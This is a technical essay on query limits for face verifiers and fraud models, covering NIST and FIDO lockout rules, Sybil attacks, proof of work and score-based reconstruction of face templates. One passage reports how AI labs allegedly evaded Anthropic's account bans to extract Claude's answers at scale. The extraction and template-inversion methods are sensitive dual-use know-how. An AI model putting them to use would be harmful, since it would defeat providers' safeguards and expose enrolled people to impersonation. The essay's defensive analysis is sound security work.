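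Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which the company helped a financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to use AI-generated photographs to get past its remote identity check for loan applications. The attempts involved 88 devices and 5,702 fraudulent accounts, or about 1.4 attempts per account. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* calls them injection attacks, but Group-IB calls them deepfake fraud attempts and doesn't say how each picture reached the system.

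Group-IB dates the attempts to January to August 2025, yet counts 1,618 of them in the last four months of 2024. The newly detected devices in its chart total 88 for January to August 2025, or 218 with those four earlier months included. The average was between 37 and 92 attempts per device, depending on which period the attempts cover.

On either reading, limiting attempts per device would have worked far better than limiting them per account. A cap of ten attempts per account would have permitted about 57,000 attempts, seven times as many as the fraudsters made. A cap of ten per device would have permitted between 880 and 2,180, provided that the system recognised clones and the fraudsters didn't buy more phones. Group-IB found a similar pattern in the earlier Indonesian case, where it traced more than 1,100 fraudulent accounts to 45 devices.

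Group-IB credits its new detection rules with cutting the number of new devices from 64 in November 2024 to 2 in December. But by its figures, attempts averaged about 400 a month before the new year and at least 800 a month after it. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, but attempts did not fall along with the number of new devices.

Anthropic's case involves a language model and, unlike the other two, is extraction in the full sense. The company accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of some 670 per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Just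 Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic did eventually connect the accounts. It used network addresses, details of the requests, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, along with information from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but that campaign alone produced over 13 million exchanges. (How an operator can recognise one attacker from the content of the queries is a separate subject.)

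In all three cases, somebody linked many accounts or attempts to each other, but only after the verifier or model had answered a great many of the queries. A limit needs that link beforehand. The cases can't show how often limits work, because they leave out attackers who gave up or were never caught. None of them involves copying an identity verifier. They do show that people with enough motive will spread their queries across accounts, which makes a count per account close to useless.

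### Deciding that two accounts belong to one person

A bank that wants to limit each person to 100 answers in total, however many accounts they open, has to decide whether two accounts belong to the same person. That is itself a judgement of identity, so the bank needs a second verifier to protect the first.

The bank might try using the face matcher it already has to search its existing customers for each new applicant's face. With a million customers and a false match rate of one in a million, an honest applicant would match about one stranger on average, so the bank would be questioning honest applicants. The suspect in Murcia would still have got through, because he allegedly showed a different person's face with each identity and the search would have found no repeated face.

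Douceur studied the general problem in networks of computers that know each other only through messages. He named the forging of multiple identities a *Sybil attack*, and proved several results about what a network can do without a trusted authority:

- If each identity has to demonstrate some minimum of resources, such as computing power, an attacker with ρ times the minimum can pass as ρ identities.
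- If the network doesn't test all identities at the same time, he can pass as any number, because he can use the same resources again for each test.
- If *q* accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, a group of *q* attackers can bring in as many false identities as it likes.

Customers sign up to a bank one at a time over many years, so the result about separate tests is the one that matters here. A phone that passes the bank's test today can pass it again next month under another name, unless the bank has kept a record of the phone.

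Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. A bank may still be able to count people, since it can turn to an authority such as the state, but somebody has to guarantee that each person has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for doing this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person process.

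*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) points out that many digital identity systems get their legitimacy from national identity issuers and from "know your customer" providers, the companies that check new customers for banks. Many of those providers compare faces and documents remotely, as the institution in Group-IB's case did. The effectiveness of a limit that relies on them therefore depends on how well they resist the same forgeries.

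Asking other people to vouch doesn't solve the problem either. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explains that a pianist can earn a reputation by playing in front of friends, but nobody can show their friends that they have no other identities online.

A civil register, or another source that isn't a model, can end the circle. Porcelli's proposal builds on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer, each containing identity data that must be unique within the issuing state. The wallet would present this data to a single issuer, which would return a limited number of anonymous tokens. A website would accept a token as proof that some person vouches for the visitor, and each person could appear as at most *k* visitors in a given period. This limit only holds once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, which Porcelli lists as still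 to come. People could also rent out their tokens.

Because the tokens are anonymous, a site can't link two visits by the same person. It could limit how many requests someone makes within a period, but it couldn't keep a lifetime total. A bank that wanted that total could ask the wallet for the customer's identity. It would then have state-backed confirmation of who the customer is, so it would have less need for the face comparison that was supposed to establish this.

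Operators who can't count people can still make each account expensive. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show how easily they overestimate the expense. Suppose every account needs a phone number costing *K* and other things costing *c*, and one number can support *m* accounts. An attacker who wants *g* accounts would pay g(K + c) if each needed its own number. If accounts can share numbers, he pays only

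K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates per account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also modelled Tor, an anonymity network of volunteer-run relays, which raised its limit from two relays per network address to eight in 2023. That cut the modelled cost of one attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with a relay.

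Suppose an attack needs 10,000 answers from a service that allows 100 per account, so the attacker needs 100 accounts. Suppose also that a phone number costs $1 and everything else costs 10 cents per account. The operator may think the attack costs $110, but if five accounts can share a number, it costs $30. Allowing only one account per number would raise the attacker's cost to $110 without charging ordinary customers with a single account more. But it would also shut out the second member of any household that shares a phone, and $110 would still be a low price for a copy of a bank's fraud model.

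## Frequency: rate limits, lockouts and total budgets

Once an operator has chosen what to attach a counter to, it must decide when to slow or stop the answers. A *rate limit* caps the number of queries in a given period. A *lockout* disables a way of authenticating after a set number of failures. A *total budget* caps the number of answers, acceptances as well as refusals, that one party can ever get, or that all parties together can ever get about one target. The official limits for identity checks are rate limits and lockouts, which are meant to stop guessing but may still let an attacker learn a great deal even when they succeed.

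### How each mechanism counts

The simplest rate limit is a *fixed window*. The operator allows, say, 60 queries per clock hour and resets the count on the hour. This requires storing only one number per caller, but a caller can get 120 answers within a couple of minutes by sending 60 queries just before the hour and 60 just after. A *sliding window* always counts the queries from the past 60 minutes. This prevents the double burst, but the server has to store the arrival time of each recent query.

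A *token bucket* holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* per minute until it is full. Each query uses one token, and the server refuses queries while the bucket is empty. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 1, a customer whose first picture is blurred can try again at once. A program that sends queries all day gets at most 1,450 answers on the first day.

Windows and buckets apply regardless of what the verifier decided. A counter of *consecutive failures* goes up by one with each refusal and returns to zero with an acceptance, whereas a total budget can only decrease. The operator can use the counter to trigger a fixed delay, a delay that grows with each failure, or a lockout.

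| Mechanism | Most answers after time *t* | What clears the count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, *N* per period | *N* for every period that *t* touches | The clock |
| Sliding window, *N* per period *T* | N⌈t/T⌉ | The passing of time |
| Token bucket | b + rt | The passing of time |
| Delay that starts at *d* after *f* free failures and then doubles | f + log₂(1 + t/d), if every attempt fails | An acceptance |
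| Lockout at *L* consecutive failures | L, if every attempt fails | An acceptance |
| Total budget *B* | B | Nothing |

### The limits that NIST and FIDO set

For biometrics, Temoshok and colleagues require a delay first and a lockout later. After at most five consecutive failed attempts, or 10 if the system has presentation attack detection (the check for photographs and masks) that meets their requirements, it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with such detection, it must disable biometric authentication and offer another factor if the user already has one. Agencies may set lower limits on failures. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that, after a successful login, the verifier disregard earlier failures of the authenticators the user has just used.

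The same guidelines require attack detection for faces, so a compliant face verifier gets the looser limits of 10 and 100. The delays don't add much, since the minimum time from the 11th attempt to the 100th is only 45 minutes.

A limit of 100 consecutive failures also applies to most other authenticators. Temoshok and colleagues explain it with a six-digit one-time code, which an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing in 100 attempts. If an attacker instead presents 100 strangers' faces to a face recognition system, the chance that one is accepted is about 1 in 100 at the highest false match rate (FMR) the guidelines permit.

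The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, limits the chance of a successful guess and leaves the number of attempts to follow from it. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025) covers devices such as phones and security keys. At the basic certification level, the chance that an attacker has guessed his way in after *t* days must satisfy

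P(t) ≤ max(0.017, (24t + 16)/10,000)

Vendors calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chance per attempt by the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, as with a four-digit PIN, the device may allow 170 attempts in the first 6.4 days and about one an hour after that. The next full level halves the later rate to one every two hours and requires the limit to run entirely inside a protected part of the device. Attempt counters on phones have had implementation flaws.

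The FIDO Alliance calls these limits "way too lax" and says it chose them to accommodate the PIN settings of certain phones. It recommends one of two stricter schemes. In one, the user gets three failures without penalty, then waits at least 30 seconds before the fourth attempt, one minute before the fifth, two minutes before the sixth, and so on. In the other, the device disables the biometric after the 16th failure and switches to another method the user has already set up. *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), a draft for review, keeps both the compulsory limits and the recommendations.

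### What blind guessing achieves

The formula for searching a collection also works for repeated guesses at one account. If strangers make *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᵏ

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.05% for five attempts, 0.1% for ten and 1% for a hundred. The table shows the result for each rule, assuming nobody logs in successfully on the account or device in the meantime.

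| Rule | Attempts in an hour | In a week | In a year | Chance of a false match within the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, without attack detection | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| NIST, with attack detection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| FIDO, compulsory limit at the basic level | 170 | 184 | 8,776 | 58% |
| FIDO, recommended doubling delays | 9 | 17 | 23 | 0.23% |
| FIDO, recommended switch after 16 failures | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.16% |

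Doubling the wait after each attempt severely limits the number of attempts. The 10th comes a little over an hour after the first, the 20th after about six weeks, and the 23rd after 364 days.

The formula fits attempts by many different people better than repeated attempts by one person. For biometrics, the FIDO Alliance imagines an attacker who brings an unlimited number of "friends", each of whom tries their own face. A lone stranger's five attempts with the same face aren't independent. If he scores 0.05 on the first, better light won't raise his score to 0.5 on the fifth, so his overall chance of getting in stays close to that of a single attempt. A twin, however, may get in on the first try.

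The results also depend on how reliable the stated FMR is. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules for laboratory testing, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the laboratory only has to confirm a rate below 1% for some certification levels, while the vendor documents the 1 in 10,000 figure itself. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of at least one false match would be 4.9% in five attempts and 63% in a hundred.

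Unlike NIST, the FIDO Alliance measures its false accept rate per *transaction*, which ends when the system accepts or rejects the user and may include several attempts. A system that takes three pictures before each decision could examine 15 pictures in five transactions. At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 per transaction, the stranger's chance would still be 0.05%, so the extra pictures don't help him. Anyone comparing two products that both "allow five tries" needs to know whether each maker is counting attempts or transactions.

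A per-account limit can keep each account fairly safe and still let an attacker into many of them. Suppose a service accepts a face alone, has a million accounts and allows five attempts on each. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, five million independent attempts would produce about 500 false matches, with no more than five failures on any account. Under the NIST cap of 100 attempts, the same calculation gives nearly 10,000 compromised accounts. Even with the five-attempt limit, the operator would need an FMR below 1 in 5 million to expect less than one false match. Requiring a physical authenticator, as NIST does, would work better because the attacker would need each customer's device, such as a phone, to try that customer's account.

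Like the FMR itself, this arithmetic leaves out anyone who holds a picture or a mask of the account holder.

### Why a delay postpones extraction and a budget can stop it

Unlike a guesser, who depends on luck, an attacker who wants to extract information needs a certain number of answers, *N*. If a token bucket allows *b* queries at once and *r* per hour after that, the attacker has those answers after (*N* − *b*)/*r* hours. With *N* = 3,000, *b* = 10 and *r* = 1, that takes about four months. Halving the rate doubles the wait, but at any rate above zero the attacker eventually gets all *N* answers.

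A delay can still be enough if the secret goes out of date first. If the secret stays useful for a time *L*, the operator needs

b + rL < N

If an attack needs 3,000 answers, an operator that replaces its fraud model every 90 days could give each attacker about 33 a day and stay under that total. A face stays useful to an attacker for perhaps 30 years, so the same total allows fewer than 100 answers a year, or about two a week. Many customers log in more often than that. A rate limit loose enough for legitimate users may therefore protect a model that changes often, but it can't protect an enrolled face from such an attack if the attacker is willing to wait.

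A total budget doesn't have this weakness. If *B* is smaller than *N*, the attacker can't reach *N* however long he waits. This holds only if the estimate of *N* is right, all his queries draw on the same budget, and the operator never refills it, because a budget that resets every year is a rate limit with a one-year window.

The NIST cap of 100 applies to each unbroken run of failures, so it does not set a total budget. If an account holder logged in once a day and each login cleared a shared count, the cap alone would permit up to 99 failures a day, or about 36,000 a year. Temoshok and colleagues reduce this problem by clearing the count only for the authenticators the user has just used, and by requiring a physical authenticator alongside the face. Even so, these counters barely restrain a search for the decision boundary, because many queries in such a search are accepted and acceptances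 don't count as failures.

The FIDO formula caps the chance of a successful guess, so a more accurate device may allow more attempts. At 1 in a million, the accuracy of a six-digit PIN, the compulsory limit permits 17,000 attempts in the first 6.4 days. This is consistent as a defence against guessing, since 17,000 attempts at 1 in a million are as risky as 170 at 1 in 10,000. For extraction, though, the number of answers matters more than the chance that any one is a lucky acceptance, and OWASP's rough estimate for an uninformed attacker was thousands of queries. The two recommended schemes avoid this problem because they count failures directly.

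### Charging for each answer

An operator can also allow unlimited queries but charge for each one. The effect depends on the price. At a tenth of a cent per comparison, 10,000 answers would cost $10. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) credits Golla and colleagues with a gentler version for passwords, in which a user puts down a small deposit with each login attempt and gets it back on success. A password guesser loses nearly all his deposits, but an attacker who learns from acceptances would get many of them back.

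*Proof of work* requires the caller to do computation. The server sends a string of characters, and the caller has to find an ending to add to it so that a hash, a standard scrambling function, turns the combined string into a number starting with *k* zero bits. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the caller tries about 2ᵏ endings on average, and each additional zero bit doubles that number. The server checks the solution with a single calculation.

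Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, require callers to solve a puzzle before they receive the model's unaltered answer, and make the puzzle harder the more a caller seems to be learning. They train 50 or 250 auxiliary models on the operator's data and have them vote on every query. An answer reveals little about the data when the auxiliary models agree, and more when they disagree. The server adds up this estimated leakage for each user, compares the total with that expected of an honest user who has sent the same number of queries, and makes the solving time grow exponentially with the difference.

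They tested the method on models that classify small images. These are their results for a model that sorts photographs into ten categories, with fidelity again meaning agreement with the original:

| Who is asking, and with which pictures | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, pictures of the usual kind | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |
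| Attacker, pictures from another collection | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64% |
| The same attacker with more queries | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 89% |
| Attacker, artificial pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 88% |
| Attacker, pictures of the usual kind and a better training method | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 92% |

The method slows an attacker who queries the model with pictures from another collection by a factor of more than 100, and one who uses artificial pictures by a factor of about nine, while it delays an honest user by 34 seconds. But it hardly slows the attacker who makes the best copy in the table, because his pictures look like other users' pictures. He trains his copy on unlabelled pictures as well as the model's answers, which makes it much better than the copy an honest user's queries would produce.

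Dziedzic and colleagues note that such an attacker needs a supply of suitable pictures, which may be hard to collect. Collecting them would be easy for an attack on a face verifier, because ordinary photographs of faces are widely available. Realistic combinations of devices, locations and typing speeds would be harder to find, so the method might protect a fraud model better. The table is not a measurement of either, because both differ considerably from a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories.

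Even a large slowdown, such as twenty-four hours on one computer, would inconvenience a student but not a company. An attacker can also solve puzzles on many machines at once, while customers with old phones wait longer than those with new ones. The running total is kept per account, so an attacker can evade it, like any other per-account counter, by spreading queries across several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to address this, but they leave testing to future work.

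### Honest users who keep failing

The premise of honest use is that a limit low enough to stop an attacker still serves genuine customers. NIST recommends keeping the false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. If failures were independent, a customer at a 5% FNMR would fail five times in a row with probability 0.05⁵, or once in 3.2 million logins. A service with a million logins a day would see this about twice a week, and would almost never see ten failures in a row.

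A customer who fails once is more likely to fail again, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a dark corridor, a cracked camera lens or a jaw swollen from dental work, is usually still there on the second attempt. Some people also fail more often than others every day because their reference picture is poor.

Suppose that in 95% of logins each attempt fails with a probability of 1%, and that in the other 5% something is wrong and each attempt fails with a probability of 81%. The average FNMR on a first attempt is still 5%. But if everybody keeps trying, 1.7% of logins now reach five failures and 0.6% reach ten. With a million logins a day, about 17,000 customers would meet a limit of five and 6,000 would meet a limit of ten. These numbers are invented, and people are less patient than the example assumes, but an operator still can't work out from an average error rate how many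 customers its limit will stop.

A hundred failures in a row remain practically impossible in this example. Even a customer with a broken camera would have to keep trying for 45 minutes to reach that number. So the NIST lockout should almost never affect an honest user whose account isn't under attack. The same would not be true of a lockout after five failures.

Passwords show the same trade-off. In simulations with real password collections, Blocki and Zhang found that locking an account after three wrong passwords shut out 4% of users who were not under attack. A limit of ten shut out far fewer of them but let an attacker into 1% of accounts. They propose adding a second counter, which goes up with each wrong password by the estimated share of all users who have chosen that password. The account locks when the total gets too high. Two very popular passwords can be enough to lock it, while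 someone who half remembers a long phrase can try many versions. In one simulation, this cut the attacker's success to 0.05% and unwanted lockouts to 0.08%.

This second counter is close to a total budget, although only wrong guesses count toward it. A face verifier could use a similar counter that gives near misses less weight, since an account holder in bad light usually scores higher than a stranger. This would work well against blind guessing but badly against extraction, because an attacker who is getting close to the threshold also produces near misses.

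A true total budget has the opposite problem from a lockout, because a customer uses it up mostly by logging in successfully. The operator could exempt logins from her registered phone and count only attempts from unfamiliar devices. If she makes 20 such attempts a year, a budget of 200 lasts ten years. This would protect her template from strangers, but it wouldn't limit a customer who studies the shared threshold through his own account and registered phone.

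### Locking somebody out on purpose

Any lockout that strangers can trigger also lets them keep the account holder out. They need no skill and no picture of her, only enough failed attempts to reach the limit. The stricter the limit, the fewer attempts this takes. If a service locks accounts after five failures, the five million guesses that opened about 500 accounts would also lock the other 999,500. The 0.08% that Blocki and Zhang report excludes such lockouts, since it covers only accounts that nobody is attacking.

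How much harm a lockout does depends on what the customer can still use. Under the NIST rules for biometrics, a customer who loses her face login can use another factor if she has one. The consequences are worse for other authenticators, because the verifier disables the authenticator and the customer has to reconnect it to her account. If somebody fails too many times with two authenticators used together, such as a password and a cryptographic key, the customer loses both.

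Temoshok and colleagues list three optional remedies. The verifier can set a bot-detection challenge before each attempt. It can make the claimant wait longer as the account approaches its limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. Or it can use fraud-scoring signals to judge whether an attempt fits the customer's usual behaviour.

The challenge is the weakest of these against a determined attacker. At the old price of a dollar per thousand solved puzzles, a hundred failed attempts on one account would cost ten cents, although the same attack on a million accounts would cost $100,000. Growing delays give the operator time to notice and warn the customer, but if the delay applies to the whole account, the customer has to wait too. An attacker who fails once an hour could then keep her waiting for at least the first few days without triggering the lockout.

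Behavioural signals deal more directly with the problem of strangers locking customers out, since the verifier can slow down attempts from an unknown device and still answer the customer's usual phone. They help least when the customer has just bought a new phone or is travelling abroad. Checking the phone's key before the face avoids most of the problem, because a stranger without the phone can't add to the count of failed face checks. Someone who has stolen the phone can still trigger a lockout, but in that case the customer will want one.

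## What similarity scores reveal

A customer who fails a face check at a bank's login page usually learns only that it failed. A developer who sends pictures to a commercial comparison service may see one score 31.7 out of 100 and the next 32.4, which shows which picture came closer. Limiting queries works only if useful extraction needs more answers than a tolerable limit allows, and this is least likely to hold when the answers are this detailed. In published attacks, the number of scores used against one victim fell from 135,000 in 2004 to 100 in 2024.

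### Climbing towards a face

An attacker who can see similarity scores can raise a picture's score by trial and error. He submits a face, changes it slightly, submits it again, and keeps the change only if the score rose. This method, called *hill-climbing*, requires no knowledge of the model.

Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, built each change to the image from *eigenfaces*, patterns of light and dark that a computer derives from a collection of photographs. Combining these patterns can approximate any face. Each step picked one pattern at random, tried it at 15 strengths and kept the one that scored best. This limits the search to pictures that look roughly like faces, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures.

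Adler was testing a defence recommended by the BioAPI Consortium, which published a specification for biometric software. The consortium had recommended that products return only rounded scores. If scores are rounded to large steps, a small change to the picture usually doesn't change the score, so an attacker using hill climbing can't tell whether the change improved the match.

Adler got around this by having his program add noise to one quarter of the image until the rounded score just dropped a level. The unrounded score was then just below a rounding threshold, so a small improvement in the opposite quarter was enough to raise the rounded score again. Once the program had found the best change, it removed the noise and moved on.

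The target was a commercial face recognition program, and each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer of the time. Because raw scores are hard to interpret, Adler converted them into a confidence, the probability that a pair with that score shows the same person. The confidence started at 0.229 and rose to 0.998 with practically no rounding, 0.997 with moderate rounding and 0.978 with the coarsest rounding, where a single step could shift it by up to 10.6 percentage points.

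Rounding the scores slowed the reconstruction but did not prevent it. Adler concedes that the picture obtained under the coarsest rounding would not have passed a system set to accept 1% of strangers, and he tried only five target faces. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) also found that rounding did not stop an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the best-scoring faces.

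Hill-climbing has become more efficient since, but not by enough to matter for rate limits. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DarkerBB that uses 1,024 eigenfaces. At each step it shifts the picture a little in a random direction and a little in the opposite one, compares the two scores, and moves in the direction that scored higher. The paper reports a total of about 40,000 queries per face, but elsewhere gives 20,000.

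When Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced one photograph in each genuine pair of a standard test with a reconstruction, the attacked model's accuracy fell only from 99.83% to 99.78%. A model that the attack had not queried reached 92.23% accuracy on the same reconstructions. But the researchers say that so many queries may be impractical against a service with rate limits, and that the method needs finely graded scores. A total limit of a thousand scores per enrolled person would seem safe if hill-climbing were the best an attacker could do.

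### Each score as an equation

Hill-climbing uses a similarity score only to decide which picture is a better match, but the number itself contains much more information. *Synthesizing Face Images From Match Scores* (Swearingen, 2022) illustrates this with an unknown face that scores 0.2 with Alice and 0.6 with Bob, and so must look more like Bob. With scores against enough known faces, an attacker can work out what the unknown face looks like.

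Suppose templates consisted of two numbers instead of 512. The victim's template is (f₁, f₂), it has length one, and the attacker wants to find it. He submits a picture whose own template he knows to be (1, 0), and the verifier returns a score of 0.6. The score is the sum of the products, so

1 × f₁ + 0 × f₂ = 0.6

and f₁ is 0.6. Since the template has length one, f₂ must be either 0.8 or −0.8. He then submits a picture with the template (0.8, −0.6), which scores exactly 0:

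0.8 × f₁ − 0.6 × f₂ = 0

With f₁ = 0.6, this gives f₂ = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, so two scores have determined the whole template. With a threshold of 0.7, the verifier would have rejected both pictures, and the second looked nothing like the victim.

The same algebra works in 512 dimensions. Each score is one linear equation in 512 unknowns, so 512 scores for sufficiently different pictures determine the template. The attacker can choose all the pictures in advance and use the same ones for every victim. Such queries are *non-adaptive*, whereas a hill-climber's are *adaptive*, because each depends on earlier answers. (The difference matters again for detection, since adaptive queries form a trail of near-identical pictures.)

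Swearingen credits Mohanty and colleagues with generating faces from scores in 2007, by modelling the matcher with a set of "break-in" pictures. The faces fooled simple matchers of that period. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* applies the equations to modern neural templates that the operator encrypts. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compare two templates without decrypting them. This protects the stored templates from a thief, but many such systems output the score in readable form, and the equation is the same whether or not the stored template was encrypted.

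The experiment covered 300 people and two kinds of system. When the system returned cosine scores, 512 queries per person were enough. When it returned squared distances, the attacker needed 513, because each equation also contains the template's unknown squared length, which the attacker removes by subtracting one equation from all the others.

| System | Method | Queries | Average error of the template |
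|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Equations | 513 | practically zero |
| Squared distance | Hill-climbing | 4,000 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Cosine | Equations | 512 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Cosine | Hill-climbing | 4,000 | 0.35 |

The small error in the third row comes from noise that the encryption adds. Hill-climbing used eight times as many queries and produced a less accurate template, but that might not matter to an impostor. In the squared-distance system, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the verifier accepted anything within about 1 of the true template, so an error of 0.33 was easily small enough to get in. The extra accuracy matters to someone who wants to reconstruct the victim's face.

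The researchers then used a second program to turn the stolen templates into pictures and tested which systems would accept them. At the same FMR, with squared distances, the original system accepted at least 99% of the pictures when it held the same photograph. When both the photograph and the face model were different, 57% passed in one direction between the two models and 35% in the other. An answer leaked by one service can therefore harm its customers on other services.

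These attackers can submit templates directly to the comparison, without a camera or a picture, and can access the network that produces the templates. Somebody who controls the sensor or works inside the service might be able to do this, but a stranger at a login page would not.

### Why fewer scores than dimensions can be enough

Recovering an exact template takes 512 scores, but a verifier accepts any template within a certain angle of the enrolled one. That angle is more than 50 degrees even at a strict threshold.

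Suppose the attacker's pictures have *k* templates that are all perpendicular to one another. Their scores reveal the part of the victim's template that lies in those *k* directions and nothing about the rest. If the directions are random, the cosine between the revealed part and the whole template is about

√(k/512)

With 100 scores this is 0.44, and with 128 it is 0.5. The attacker therefore needs about 512τ² scores to reach a threshold *τ*. Kim and colleagues measured the thresholds below for one open-source model.

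| FMR | Threshold | Scores needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.198 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.253 | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 | 49 |
| 1 in a million | 0.542 | 151 |

The formula is idealised, since it assumes exact scores, perfectly perpendicular pictures and an attacker who knows every template he submits. Experiments give numbers of the same order of magnitude. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (2025) describes an attack in which a service provider receives readable scores from a separate, encrypted database and submits computer-generated faces to learn its users' templates. The median number of scores needed to pass as a user was 50 at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, between 55 and 60 at 1 in 10,000, and between 130 and 192 at 1 in 100,000.

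These figures are medians, so half of the victims took more scores. The smallest number tried was 50, so the figures for the looser thresholds may be too high. With 400 unrounded scores, the recovered templates did as well as the users' genuine ones at all three thresholds.

Attackers can also improve on random directions, because the templates of real faces vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A score along a direction with more variation reveals more about the face. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) report in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that using this pattern cut the number of scores needed by up to a factor of five compared with recent attacks.

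### Borrowing the geometry of another model

To solve the equations, the attacker needs the template of every picture he submits. A commercial service keeps its network secret and returns only scores, so he doesn't have those templates. He can use templates from a surrogate model instead, because models trained by different people on different photographs arrange faces in much the same way.

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) compared ten face models. The angles between faces are similar across the models, even though the numbers in their templates have nothing obvious in common. In the same way, two maps of a city can show the same distances when one has north at the top and the other has east. When each model compared its own templates, it accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average at an FMR of 1%. When one template came from a different model, the average was 95% after a linear conversion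 and 91% after a pure rotation.

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) confirms that simple linear conversions align the templates of independently trained models. It concludes that someone who holds templates from two systems could match people across them, so replacing leaked templates with ones from a new model may protect customers less than it appears to.

An attacker can therefore download an open-source model, compute his pictures' templates with it, and treat the service's scores as if they came from that model. The equations are then slightly wrong, and how much this matters depends on the pictures. In the two-number example, suppose the second picture had the template (0.995, 0.1), almost the same as the first. An error of 0.02 in its score would shift f₂ by 0.2. If its template were (0, 1), perpendicular to the first, the same error would shift f₂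 by only 0.02.

Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) built their attack on this in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*. They prepared a set of artificial faces whose templates are nearly perpendicular to one another, called an *orthogonal face set*, and submitted the same faces for every victim. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) reuses the attack to measure how much other image models reveal about identity, and it describes the remaining steps, which involve no trial and error. The attacker solves the equations for the best approximate template in the surrogate's space, and a separate network turns it into a small picture.

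With 100 scores per victim, more than 20% of the resulting pictures passed AWS's face comparison on each of three test sets, and more than 96% passed the open-source model CosFace. Earlier score-based attacks had used over 50,000 scores. However, when the later team repeated the attack at the threshold of 99 that AWS recommends for law enforcement, the success rate was well below 1%, so in 2024 an operator could still argue that a sensible threshold solved the problem.

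### The 2026 attack

That reply lasted two years. The August 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues (a different Kim leads it, but the two teams overlap) begins by working out why the older attack fell short, and finds three sources of error:

- The surrogate and the target arrange faces slightly differently, so the scores don't quite fit the equations.
- A hundred equations can't determine 512 unknowns.
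- The network that turns a template into a picture is imperfect, and the finished picture's template is not the one the attacker asked for.

Removing the three errors one after another showed how much each contributed. With all three present, the forged faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with their victims, and about 0.2% passed a threshold of 0.52. Attacking a copy of the surrogate, which removes the mismatch, raised the average to 0.46. Assuming a perfect conversion into pictures as well raised it to 0.53. Finally, choosing the 100 directions in which faces vary most raised it to 0.64, and more than 97% of the forged faces then passed.

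The improved attack reduces all three errors without any more queries about the victim. It uses those better directions and a better picture network. It also corrects for the mismatch by having the service compare the artificial faces with each other, an idea from *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025). For 100 faces this takes 4,950 extra comparisons, which the attacker makes only once.

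The table shows the share of victims whose forged picture AWS accepted when the attack used 100 similarity scores per victim. The first two results columns come from the 2026 team's rerun of the 2024 method.

| Test photographs | 2024 method, threshold 80 | 2024 method, threshold 99 | 2026 method, threshold 80 | 2026 method, threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (everyday photographs) | 21.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 92.8% |
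| CFP-FP (front and side views) | 14.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| AgeDB (people at different ages) | 15.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 96.9% |

The success rate on the LFW photographs ranged from 33% to 89% against three open-source models at an FMR of one in a million. It was lowest against the model whose architecture, training photographs and training method all differed from the surrogate's.

The attack assumes a lot of access. The attacker can upload image files and see their scores against the victim's enrolled face, without having to get past a camera or a check for masks. He knows nothing about the victim, the network or the threshold. The researchers enrolled the test faces themselves and did not attack a working identity check. They also counted a forgery as a success when it matched the same photograph they had enrolled and reconstructed.

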